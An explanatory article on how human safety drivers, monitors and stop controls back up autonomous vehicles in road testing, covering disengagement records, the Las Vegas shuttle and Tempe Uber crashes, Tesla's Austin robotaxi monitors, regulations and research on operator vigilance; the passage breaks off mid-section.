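# Safety drivers, stop buttons and disengagement records in autonomous vehicle testing

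## How a human operator backs up a test vehicle

Companies test self-driving cars, trucks and shuttles on public roads while the technology is still unfinished. Often a person, called the operator, watches the vehicle drive and can take control of it or make it stop. The operator may sit behind the wheel, elsewhere in the cabin or at a desk with a live link to the vehicle. The operator backs up the automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving, at least under stated conditions.

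Test programmes use human operators because nobody yet knows all the system's faults, and because the public shares the road with it. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must test its vehicles in controlled conditions before testing them on public roads. Those conditions must simulate the intended roads as closely as practicable, and the manufacturer must reasonably conclude that the vehicles are safe to operate there. But track tests include only the situations that somebody thought to stage. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) examines the first reports that manufacturers sent to California. Between September 2014 and November 2015, six companies reported 2,769 occasions on which the system detected a failure or the person in the driver's seat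 had to take over immediately for safety. These figures come from early systems and are no guide to present ones, but they give a sense of how much remained to be found once the vehicles left the track.

### The system, its limits and the people around it

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which California refers to in its own rules. SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes it. "All the driving" covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time.

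The stated conditions are called the operational design domain. They include the roads, speeds and weather for which the developer has designed the system. SAE International gives the example of a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, during the day and on prescribed roads. The truck needs a human driver at night or on any other road.

A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat of a test vehicle who watches the road and can take over immediately. California's legal definition of a test driver is similar. A safety monitor supervises from another position and may only be able to stop the vehicle. Tesla, for example, placed staff in the front passenger seat on its early robotaxi rides.

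Terminology varies between publications. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guide, calls the safety driver an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". SAE International's *J3018* (2020), road-testing guidance that SAE revised to include the consortium's material, uses the same term. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), the British government's guidance on trials, uses "safety driver" for someone who may be outside the vehicle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who write about safety arguments for machine learning, use "safety monitor" for a part of the software rather than a person.

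### Why a supervised test vehicle is not a car with driver assistance

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (wherever a typically skilled human could drive). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the human remains the driver and must keep watching the road. Cars with Level 2 systems are on general sale. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over, so someone must be ready to do so. A Level 4 system handles its own failures without human help within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. Level 5 removes that restriction.

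SAE International assigns a level of automation according to what the developer intends the finished feature to do, so a Level 4 design stays Level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it. To a bystander, the test vehicle looks like Level 2, because the car steers while a human watches the road. Lv and colleagues did classify the early California test vehicles as Level 2, an approach SAE rejects, because their drivers had to take over immediately, without the comfortable transition that a Level 3 system allows.

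SAE's reading is more useful for anyone who works with test records. The driver of a Level 2 car does part of the driving for the whole trip, and correcting the steering is ordinary use of the product. The safety driver in a Level 4 test vehicle backs up a system that its developer wants to run without a human driver, so each correction may be evidence of how close the system is to that goal.

Lv and colleagues do have a point about the workload, though. The safety driver cannot sit back as a future passenger will, and cannot wait for an alert either, even if the design is a Level 3 one that issues alerts. The Department for Transport expects the operator to monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, so as to resume control even if the system makes no request. (The department revised its safety driver requirements in June 2026 to simplify and clarify them, according to the update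 history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the web page that carries the code.)

### One test drive

Suppose a developer sends a Level 4 car around a city district with a safety driver and a co-driver, the two-person crew that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends for early testing. Before they leave, an operations manager briefs them on software changes since their last drive, the system's known limitations, the route and the weather. The crew checks the tyres, lights and sensors. The safety driver then drives the car by hand to the start of the route and switches on the automated driving system, which will engage only inside its operational design domain. An indicator shows which mode the car is in, because if the safety driver believes the system is steering when it is off, nobody is driving the car.

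While the system drives, the safety driver's job, according to the consortium, is to anticipate a failure and control the vehicle if one occurs. In practice, the safety driver looks at where the car will be in a few seconds and considers whether a competent driver would do the same. The co-driver watches the system's displays and takes notes so the safety driver can watch the road.

A few minutes later a vehicle ahead stops and the test car fails to slow down, as in one of the cases Lv and colleagues list. The safety driver brakes, which in this car also switches off the automated driving system, and then drives manually. The on-board recorder stores the time of the intervention, and the co-driver adds a note. When the road is clear, the safety driver switches the system back on. After the trip the crew review the event with the engineers, who log the fault for investigation and add it to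 the limitations in the next crew's briefing.

A disengagement is the end of automated driving during a test, whether the system or the operator ends it. The braking caused one, and so did switching the system off at the end of the route, although that was not a fault. Legal definitions count only some disengagements, but in everyday speech the word can include stopping for a rest break. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium found these different uses confusing, so it explains the term once and then avoids it.

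### Handing over, taking over and ordering a stop

In a handover, the system detects that it cannot carry on and returns the driving to a human. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 system with a failed radar sensor issues a request to intervene and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds while the person resumes control. Real handovers can be less orderly. In one early California case, data transmission problems on the vehicle's internal network shut off automated control.

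The developer also needs a plan for an operator who does not respond. In that case, the Department for Transport expects the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition as far as is reasonably possible. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may stop on the shoulder with its hazard lights on or stop in its lane. A Level 4 system should be able to reach this state by itself, so automated driving can end without a handover.

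In a takeover, the operator assumes manual control using the wheel, a pedal or a switch. This completes a handover, but operators also take over when the system has raised no alarm. Lv and colleagues give the example of a test vehicle that moved uncomfortably close to a parked car. Other unprompted takeovers were precautions, such as giving a cyclist extra room. A log entry for an unprompted takeover records the operator's judgement and does not by itself show whether the vehicle would have hit anything.

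How quickly a human can take over depends on the vehicle's design. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay giving up control, for instance in the middle of a tight curve, until the human's steering shows that he or she is fully back in charge. Such a delay is hard to reconcile with California's rules, which require a safety driver to be capable of taking over at any time. A developer who plans such a delay for the finished product has to decide whether the test vehicle should have it too.

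The operator can press a stop button, a physical or on-screen control that orders the vehicle to halt without giving the operator steering or pedals, so no human takes over the driving. For example, if a slow shuttle with no steering wheel rolls towards a child on a campus path, the attendant can press the button to make it brake. The attendant controls only when the stop is ordered, and cannot steer round the child or move the shuttle out of the way of whatever is behind it. SAE International describes vehicles that respond to an emergency stop lever by pulling onto a shoulder if there is one, or by stopping in their path.

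A stop control with no other controls suits slow vehicles best, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same brakes, the braking distance from 45 mph is nine times that from 15 mph. The Department for Transport accepts a stop control alone as the minimum only for vehicles that are used away from public roads and cannot exceed 15 mph.

A stop order can also be hard to log accurately. SAE describes a Level 4 system as switching off only after the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition or a human is driving. If the recorder stores only when the system switches off, the recorded time will be later than the button press, and the operator's reaction will look slower than it was.

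Programmes that pool these events lose information. A handover shows that the system detected its own trouble, while an unprompted takeover or a stop order suggests that the system may have missed something, provided the operator's judgement was sound. For the manufacturer with by far the most miles in the early California reports, Lv and colleagues calculated one handover per 1,026 miles and one unprompted takeover per 3,398 miles in the last quarter of 2014. A year later the figures were 5,749 and 6,878. Both kinds of event had become less frequent, but handovers had gone from more than three times as common as unprompted takeovers to only about a fifth more common. A larger share of the recorded trouble was therefore reported only because a person had been watching, though these figures cover one company over one year and may not hold more generally.

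### What the person in charge has to settle

Whoever runs a test programme has to choose the controls early, because they determine what an operator can do. A safety monitor with a stop button could have halted the car in the example above, but could not have steered it into the next lane. The operator also has to stay ready, which gets harder as the system improves because, as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium points out, rarer failures mean longer periods of vigilance between them. Even an alert operator can act too late, so the crew needs to know before the drive which situations call for intervention and roughly how many seconds they will have to respond to each.

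Every intervention needs a record. The Department for Transport recommends that recorders store the operator's interventions and their times alongside speed, steering and braking, at least ten times a second, which is enough to work out afterwards whether the operator or the system was controlling the vehicle. Somebody also has to review the record, including the long stretches without interventions, which may mean that the system drove well, that the route was easy or that the operator had stopped paying attention.

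The remaining decision is when to remove the operator. British trial organisers are expected to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the trial can run safely. *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), from the national standards body BSI, sets out the requirements for one. The standard applies where a safety driver or safety operator inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene. A developer who wants to remove that person needs a different argument, and much of the evidence for it will come from drives with that person still on board.

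## Choosing where the operator sits and what the stop control does

A developer can put the operator in the driver's seat, in the front passenger seat, in a car following the test vehicle, or at a remote station. The position determines what the operator can see and control, and how many components must work for a stop command to reach the brakes.

| Position | What the operator sees | What the operator can command | What can delay or block the command |
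|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | The road, the mirrors and the car's displays | Steering, brakes, accelerator, horn, switching the system off | The operator's own reaction; a system that gives up control gradually |
| Front passenger seat | Nearly the same road, but with mirrors set for someone else | Usually only a stop | A slow or frozen touchscreen; software between the button and the brakes |
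| Following car | The back of the test vehicle and the traffic around it | Whatever the radio link carries, at most a stop in a simple set-up | A lost signal; traffic that separates the two cars |
| Remote station | Camera images and vehicle data | Anything from advice to full remote driving | Network delay or loss; other vehicles that need attention |

An operator in the driver's seat can brake, steer round an obstacle or accelerate out of a junction. In most production cars, the brake pedal still works if the driving computer crashes. However, a safety driver who can nudge the wheel may correct small errors before they develop, so the developer learns less about how the system would have coped alone.

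The crew of a following car can see a cyclist coming up behind the test vehicle, but they have a poor view of whatever is directly in front of it. They also have to send the stop order by radio. Machine builders normally treat a lost signal as a stop order, so on a road, poor reception can halt the vehicle in its lane. If the vehicle is instead allowed to continue without a signal, nobody is supervising it.

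The California DMV defines two separate jobs for remote staff. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Delay matters more for remote driving, since a car at 30 mph travels over 13 metres in a second. For driverless tests, California wants the manufacturer's safety case to give the average and maximum delay between vehicle and remote assistant, and to explain how the manufacturer tested its operations against such delays. Planning around the maximum is safer, because the average can be low even if the link is sometimes nearly useless.

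### From the button to the brakes

The simplest stop control is a switch on its own wire. Current flows through the switch whenever the vehicle is running. Pressing the button breaks the circuit. When the brake controller loses the current, it cuts the drive power and applies the brakes without involving the driving computer. A broken wire has the same effect, so a fault in the circuit stops the vehicle instead of leaving the operator with a button that doesn't work.

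The signal from a touchscreen button usually takes a longer route to the brakes. The screen registers the touch, the display computer turns it into a message, and the vehicle's network carries the message to the driving computer, which plans a stop and sends a request to the brakes. Any of these steps can be slow or fail, and the driving computer may be the component that has gone wrong. A programme can check whether the button depends on the driving computer by freezing that computer on a closed track, pressing the button and seeing whether the vehicle still brakes.

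Engineers who design stop controls often start from ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. It requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other command. The control must be red and easy to reach. Once pressed, it must stay latched until someone resets it by hand, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines the kinds of stop that qualify. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on to bring them to a controlled stop and then removes it.

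Much of this applies to cars. Category 1 suits them better because a car that loses power keeps rolling and may lose its steering assistance, while a controlled stop keeps the steering and anti-lock brakes working until the wheels stop. The hazard lights and any radio link still need power after the car has stopped.

The assumption that stopping is safe does not carry over from industrial machinery to traffic. A stopped conveyor is nearly always safer than a running one, so ISO 13850 is meant to let the operator press the button without weighing the consequences. In traffic, the operator has to weigh them. In the first days of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, one car drove for about six seconds in a lane meant for oncoming traffic, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. A stop order at that moment would have left the car in the path of any oncoming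 vehicles.

Pulling over gets the vehicle out of the lane, but a pull-over command depends on the driving computer, because only the automated driving system can find a gap, steer into it and keep tracking other road users. A command to stop in lane can work independently of that computer. The choice between them depends on what has gone wrong. If the system is driving well and a passenger feels ill, pulling over is better, but if the system has failed to detect a truck, the operator needs the brakes.

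Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, gives riders two ways to stop the car. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), pressing the STOP button between the ceiling lights makes the car pull over as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway. Pulling the door lever fully upwards makes the car stop in its lane, although at high speed it may pull over instead. The control marked STOP therefore gives the slower response, which a frightened rider may not expect. It is hard to call the button an emergency stop in the sense of ISO 13850, because the driving system controls when and where the car stops. Tesla warns riders that ending a trip improperly can itself cause an accident.

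The developer also has to decide what allows the vehicle to move again. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire and rescue crews, says the car is designed to end automated driving and park when a passenger unbuckles or when a door opens and stays open. Tesla recommends blocking the door open to keep the car from re-engaging, which is a weaker safeguard than a latched stop. Crews who want to be certain can cut a low-voltage cable loop, which opens the switches between the high-voltage battery and the motor. This does not rely on the driving software, but one loop is under the bonnet and the other is behind interior trim, so someone in a moving car could not use this method.

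If the stop control latches when nobody is on board, the vehicle blocks its lane until staff arrive. A remote reset shortens the wait, but the person giving it may be unable to see a child standing close to the bumper. A reasonable rule for a test programme is to keep the system off after any stop order until a named person has checked the surroundings and cleared it to restart, and to record that person's name in the log.

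### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, a truck in Las Vegas reversed into a self-driving shuttle that had already stopped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, in 2019. The shuttle, a Navya Arma with no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on its first day of public service. Its permitted top speed was 16 mph.

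The truck driver was backing into an alley. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres because its software was set to stop 3 metres short of any obstacle. When the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and moving at 0.56 mph, the attendant pressed one of the two emergency stop buttons on the wall. The button turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and switched on the hazard lights. The truck kept moving, and its right front tyre hit the shuttle 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped, causing minor damage and no injuries.

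Pressing the stop button made almost no difference because the shuttle was about to stop anyway. Sounding the horn or moving the shuttle a few metres out of the truck's way might have helped, but both required a hand-held controller, which the attendant had left in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. He and the passengers waved, and he struck the window with his palm. The truck driver had been watching a pedestrian in the alley and turned back towards the shuttle only as he hit it, but he might have heard a horn while looking away.

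The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not intended for emergencies. That matched the policy of Keolis, which ran the shuttle. Yet when Keolis applied to import the vehicle, it had told the federal road safety regulator that trained drivers would be positioned where they could take control if needed. Navya's staff in Lyon could watch the shuttle live and had the technical means to drive it remotely, but they did not because network delay made that unsafe.

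The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver reversing into the alley because he expected the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish. It named the attendant's lack of access to manual control as a contributing factor. Keolis afterwards told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available. A programme that relies on a stop button should check before its first trip whether the operator can sound a horn or move the vehicle once it has stopped.

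### Injuries from hard braking

A hard stop can also injure the people inside the vehicle. TechCrunch obtained workplace injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration for people who test cars for Waymo and Zoox. The records show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026). The injuries included whiplash and sprains, and Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* also lists back pain.

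Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, most of them from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

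These are mostly accounts of automated systems braking or swerving on their own, so they don't show how often stop buttons hurt people. A count of 24 also can't be turned into a rate without the hours or miles driven. But the injured people supervised test cars professionally and had good reason to expect sudden stops. A passenger reading a phone will be less prepared. Carrier Management described a video of a robotaxi in Austin braking suddenly for no visible reason, jerking the passenger forward and throwing their belongings to the floor.

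The braking profile, meaning how quickly the force builds and how high it goes, is therefore a safety decision. A gentle stop protects the occupants and gives traffic behind more time to react, but it uses more road. One compromise is to brake firmly when the operator presses the stop button and use full force only if the vehicle's sensors also detect something close ahead. However, if the operator pressed the button because the sensors had missed a truck, the vehicle will brake too gently. Where the operator is the only protection against a missed obstacle, the button should trigger hard braking, and the programme should require seat belts and accept that some false alarms will hurt people.

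### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with Model Y cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. About 60 hours after the launch, Dave Lee, a passenger and Tesla investor, filmed what Teslarati called the first true intervention by a monitor (*Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor*). The car was steering into a kerbside space to drop him off while a UPS truck reversed into the same space. The monitor pressed "Stop in Lane" on the central touchscreen, and the car stopped short of the truck.

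Commentators disagree about who was at fault. Teslarati suggested that the truck might have cut the car off, while Futurism blamed the car for failing to recognise a large truck with its reversing lights on. Torque News reported that the car stopped instantly after the monitor pressed the touchscreen, but flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Tesla Robotaxi Crime Stopped by Driver* counts five seconds between the monitor noticing the problem and pressing the screen. Both could be right, because Torque News describes the car's response time and the blog post describes the monitor's. The post also asks what would have happened if the touchscreen had failed.

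The monitors may have had a second control. Aregay, also writing for Torque News, noted that they kept their fingers over the button that opens the passenger door in an ordinary Model Y, and that many people believed Tesla had turned that button into an emergency stop. The Cybercab's door lever now works roughly that way, which makes the belief plausible but doesn't confirm it.

A stop-only control suited the UPS incident because the car was moving slowly and only had to brake, but other incidents needed someone to steer. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* (2025) describes a ride taken by Ark Invest, an investment firm that holds Tesla shares, in which the car failed to make a left turn and got stuck in traffic. The monitor had to get out, walk round to the driver's seat and drive the car manually. Futurism's *The "Robo" Is Silent* describes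 an earlier case in which a monitor changed seats to steer a car that was struggling after a tight car park. Futurism noted that it was unclear why the monitor had not left the job to a remote operator.

Electrek argued that Tesla chose the passenger seat purely for appearances, since the same employee at the wheel could have corrected errors in more ways and would not have had to walk into traffic. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* agreed, but accepted that a monitor with a stop control was safer than no monitor. Teslarati instead took the arrangement as a sign that Tesla was confident enough in its software to leave the driver's seat empty, and cautious enough to keep someone on board for rare cases.

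The critics have the stronger argument on safety during the test, because a person in the driver's seat can do everything the passenger-seat monitor can and can also steer. Confidence in the software does not change that. A better argument for the passenger seat is that the test is closer to the final product. The monitor cannot hide the system's small errors by correcting them, and the developer learns how often a car gets stuck with nobody at the wheel. This can justify using the passenger seat late in a programme, on slow roads, after many miles with a safety driver. Even Electrek conceded in a later article that the arrangement had not added much risk while the cars stayed on surface streets at lower speeds.

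Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat on 1 September 2025, when it extended the service to highways, Electrek reported. A new Texas law on automated vehicles took effect the same day, so higher speeds may not have been the only reason for the move.

On 22 January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides with no monitor in the car. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said this applied to "a few" vehicles at first, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) reported that a passenger's video soon showed other cars following the robotaxi. The passenger thought Tesla was using them for "validation", according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. Neither Musk nor Tesla had publicly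 explained what the following cars were for when SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* appeared a few days later. If the people in those cars had a stop control, Tesla had moved its operators to where they had a worse view and a less reliable link. If they had none, they were observers and nobody in the convoy could intervene.

The unmonitored service grew slowly at first. In March, Electrek (2026) found that only one such car was operating at a time, in a small part of the Austin area. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August. Tesla's cars drove 2.1 million driverless miles in Austin between 22 January and 18 October, according to the company's own figures, reproduced in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

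As of late November 2026, the public can ride in Cybercabs without a safety monitor in Austin, where rides began in September, and in Dallas, where they began on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Unsupervised Model Ys also serve both cities. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that Tesla still uses human drivers to test Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels in states where it has no driverless permit. According to one federal crash filing it cites, a safety monitor was also in an Austin Cybercab in August.

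In an unmonitored Cybercab, the riders are the only people on board who can order a stop. The unmonitored Model Ys still have steering wheels, but their software reportedly does not respond when a passenger pulls on one, so a wheel does not guarantee manual control. Tesla also has remote staff. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the financial commentator Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and cites them to question Tesla's claim to Level 4. These interventions do not settle whether the system is Level 4, because the level reflects the developer's intended design.

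### What California, Britain and Texas require

California has two kinds of test permit, one that requires a safety driver in the driver's seat and a driverless permit that does not. The California DMV defines the driver's seat as a sitting or standing position inside the vehicle from which a person can do all the driving. A shuttle attendant who stands holding a working controller could therefore count as being in the driver's seat, while a passenger-seat monitor with only a stop button could not. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area has an employee at the wheel, and Tesla excludes that area from its driverless mileage.

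Britain specifies what the operator must be able to do, but not where the operator must be. The Department for Transport's 2023 code did not accept a stop control alone on public roads, so Tesla's original arrangement in Austin would not have met the code on a British street, even at low speed. The code is guidance, not law, but an organiser who doesn't follow it will have to explain why to insurers and, after a crash, to investigators.

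Since 2017, Texas law has allowed an automated vehicle to operate with or without a human operator physically present, so a company may choose any of the four positions. Cities cannot add their own conditions. Before Tesla's launch, a spokesman for Austin's transport department told Fortune (2025) that the city could not require the company to share information in advance. The state has since added a register of automated vehicles, which became public in May 2026. Tesla had 1,302 vehicles on it on 10 November. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) points out that the register shows how many vehicles each company may run, but not how many are carrying passengers or in which cities.

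A company that tests in more than one of these places should fit its test vehicle with controls that meet the strictest rules among them. A vehicle designed around a passenger-seat stop button can run in Texas, but its developer would need to move the operator or obtain a driverless permit before testing it on public roads in California.

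## Keeping the operator attentive

A safety driver's job gets harder as the vehicle makes fewer mistakes, because people are bad at watching for rare events, even when they try.

Psychologists have studied the problem since 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to a summary in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026). Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two ways it can happen. The observer may get worse at telling a signal from its background, or may start to require stronger evidence before reporting one. So a safety driver may fail to notice that the car is braking late, or may notice but wait too long for confirmation before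 acting.

Boredom only partly explains why attention lapses. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) reports two experiments in which people did a driving-based tracking task and a target-detection task together for about 12 minutes. The results were consistent with theories that attention lapses because of too much mental work, as well as theories that it lapses because of too little. Giving safety drivers extra jobs to keep them busy may therefore make them less attentive.

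Drivers also tend to check less as they come to trust the car. A driver who has watched it stop correctly for 500 pedestrians has good reason to expect it to stop for the next one. With attention to spare, the driver can easily be distracted by a phone or a dashboard display.

### What happens when people supervise a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged monitoring, also occurs in automated cars. Drivers in a simulator watched the road for hazards while the automation drove. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly (Space Daily, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018). In a follow-up experiment, drivers' ability to react to hazards that the automation could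 not detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes (Auto Dealer Today, *Study*, 2019). DeLucia concluded that the well-known difficulty of monitoring over time extends to automated cars (Rice University, *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers*, 2019).

Later evidence is less clear. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study that also recorded brain activity, found no overall effect of time or driving mode on how quickly people responded in a hazard detection task, although responses slowed slightly over time under partial automation and stayed fairly steady in manual driving. An older objection, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) attributes to Hancock, is that laboratories create the decrement by imposing an artificial vigil. The review counters that studies of automated driving have consistently found a decline in realistic settings, but "consistently"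 is too strong given the result in *Mind the road*. A programme should expect attention to fade within the first hour, but it should not treat 30% as a constant in its planning.

Supervisors also look in the wrong place. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) put 34 people in a modified Peugeot 308 facing a 180-degree screen and tracked their eyes as they switched between automated and manual driving. The participants had no secondary task and kept their eyes on the road in manual mode, but in automated mode they looked for long periods at the tablet showing the system's status. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze to the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. Those drivers were members of the public using a Level 3 system,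 which prompts the driver to take over when necessary. Professional safety drivers may do better, but they will also be tempted to look at a display that shows what the car has detected.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, simulated the kind of failure that a safety driver has to catch. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a rural road at 50 km/h. Each completed eight automated trials of about 103 seconds, and in every trial the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning. Drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood them when they and the system turned the steering wheel in different directions, and some complained that it resisted their corrections. Drivers had no time to become complacent with eight failures in about 14 minutes, so the experiment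 can't show how attention fades. The results suggest that a test vehicle should give way easily when the driver turns the wheel.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's data, its cabin camera and the safety driver's phone records. The modified Volvo XC90 was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, with only the safety driver on board. It was dark, but street lights lit the road. The woman was crossing outside a crosswalk.

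The sensors in the timeline include lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still | Still looking down |
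| 4.2 | Classifies her as a vehicle, again stationary | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts a vehicle travelling along the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a curve, after which an attentive driver could be expected to see the woman |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
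| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer round her; holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off, at 39 mph, because the driver has taken over | Starts to steer left |
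| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

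Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a situation called for braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), the system paused while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the system did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, so the safety driver was the only remaining protection. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

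The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

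Yet when the system warned her about 19 minutes before the crash that it was switching off, she took control 3 seconds later. She noted the event on the car's tablet and switched the system back on. A manager who saw only that entry would have had no reason to worry, but a driver can respond promptly to alarms without watching the road.

The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. The vigilance decrement, a gradual loss of concentration while monitoring, does not explain it alone, because she put the phone in the centre console before the drive started. Trust is a better explanation, since she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. It was also misconduct, because Uber banned phones, but a programme has to plan for it anyway, since other drivers were breaking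 the same rule.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other watched a laptop and made notes. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. The driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the car to object if they used a phone.

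Uber had a camera facing the driver in every car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

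The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and inadequate measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

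### Why a better vehicle can have a worse supervisor

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on self-driving car safety, argues that operators can become worse at supervising a vehicle as it improves, because rarer failures give them less practice at handling failures and more reason to trust the system. The NTSB cites supporting research from 1982, which found that people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed.

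Safety during the test depends on both the vehicle and the operator:

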